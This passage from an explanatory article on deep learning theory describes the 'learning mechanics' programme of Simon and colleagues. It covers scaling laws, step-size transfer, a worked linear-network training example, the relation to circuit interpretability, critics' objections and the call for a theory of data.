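2. Networks often become easier to analyse as their size approaches infinity, much as a gas is easier to describe than its individual molecules.
3. Some overall quantities follow simple laws. For example, test loss falls as a power of the amount of data, computation or parameters.
4. Researchers can separate the effects of settings such as step size and width. With the right scaling, the best step size for a narrow network is also nearly the best for a wide one.
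5. Different systems behave alike. Image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

A network without nonlinearities illustrates the first of these. Suppose its output is w₁w₂x and the right answer is sx, where s is the strength of the pattern it has to learn. If the two weights start equal and training takes very small steps, their product a changes at the rate

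da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Starting from a = 0.001, the network learns half of a pattern of strength 4 after 1.04 units of time, and half of a pattern of strength 1 after 3.45. Under suitable starting conditions, a larger linear network learns many patterns this way, strongest first, so it represents the data with only a few patterns for much of its training. Theorists can calculate this simplicity bias, measuring simplicity by the number of patterns. No comparable result covers nonlinear networks in general.

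Simon and colleagues expect some version of the compression account to be right, but say it still has to specify how architecture and training carry out the compression. They compare the study of circuits to biology and their own approach, learning mechanics, to physics. Researchers studying circuits have found many mechanisms, but their work remains largely qualitative and relies on human judgement. Learning mechanics could establish when the assumptions about features and circuits hold, and explain why particular circuits form.

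Two of their ten open problems bear directly on unification. The third is whether training minimises some precise measure of complexity among functions with low loss, and if so, which measure, and whether sparse features and circuits are the solution to that minimisation. If they are, the compression and circuit accounts would become parts of one theorem. The fourth is to formally define features, circuits and mechanisms, which would be necessary to state that theorem.

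Critics consider the programme too narrow to count as a theory of deep learning. It isn't meant to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned, so even complete success would leave out much of what the circuit account is meant to explain. They also argue that it has had little practical use. The clearest exception is the method for carrying step sizes over from small networks to large ones, which engineers could have found by experiment or with a much simpler model. Simon and colleagues also mention new optimisers and ways of tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, but they accept that theory plays little part in everyday practice.

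Defenders of the existing theory attribute its limited use to the lack of a theory of data. They think theorists have already learned a good deal about training. If sophisticated theories of learning reveal little about large language models, the important structure may lie in the text those models learn from. This is plausible, since results such as Cagnetta and colleagues' depend on assuming a particular structure in the data. But the learner matters too, because Isola's filing cabinet could store the same text and still be useless on a new sentence.

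Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is necessary and list it among their open problems. They suspect that networks often learn from a small set of statistics of their data, but nobody knows in general which ones. Such a theory should predict whether training on one task will help with another. It is easy to guess that learning to translate Spanish will help a network more with translating Portuguese than with playing chess, but no theory yet lets us calculate this from the data for the three tasks.
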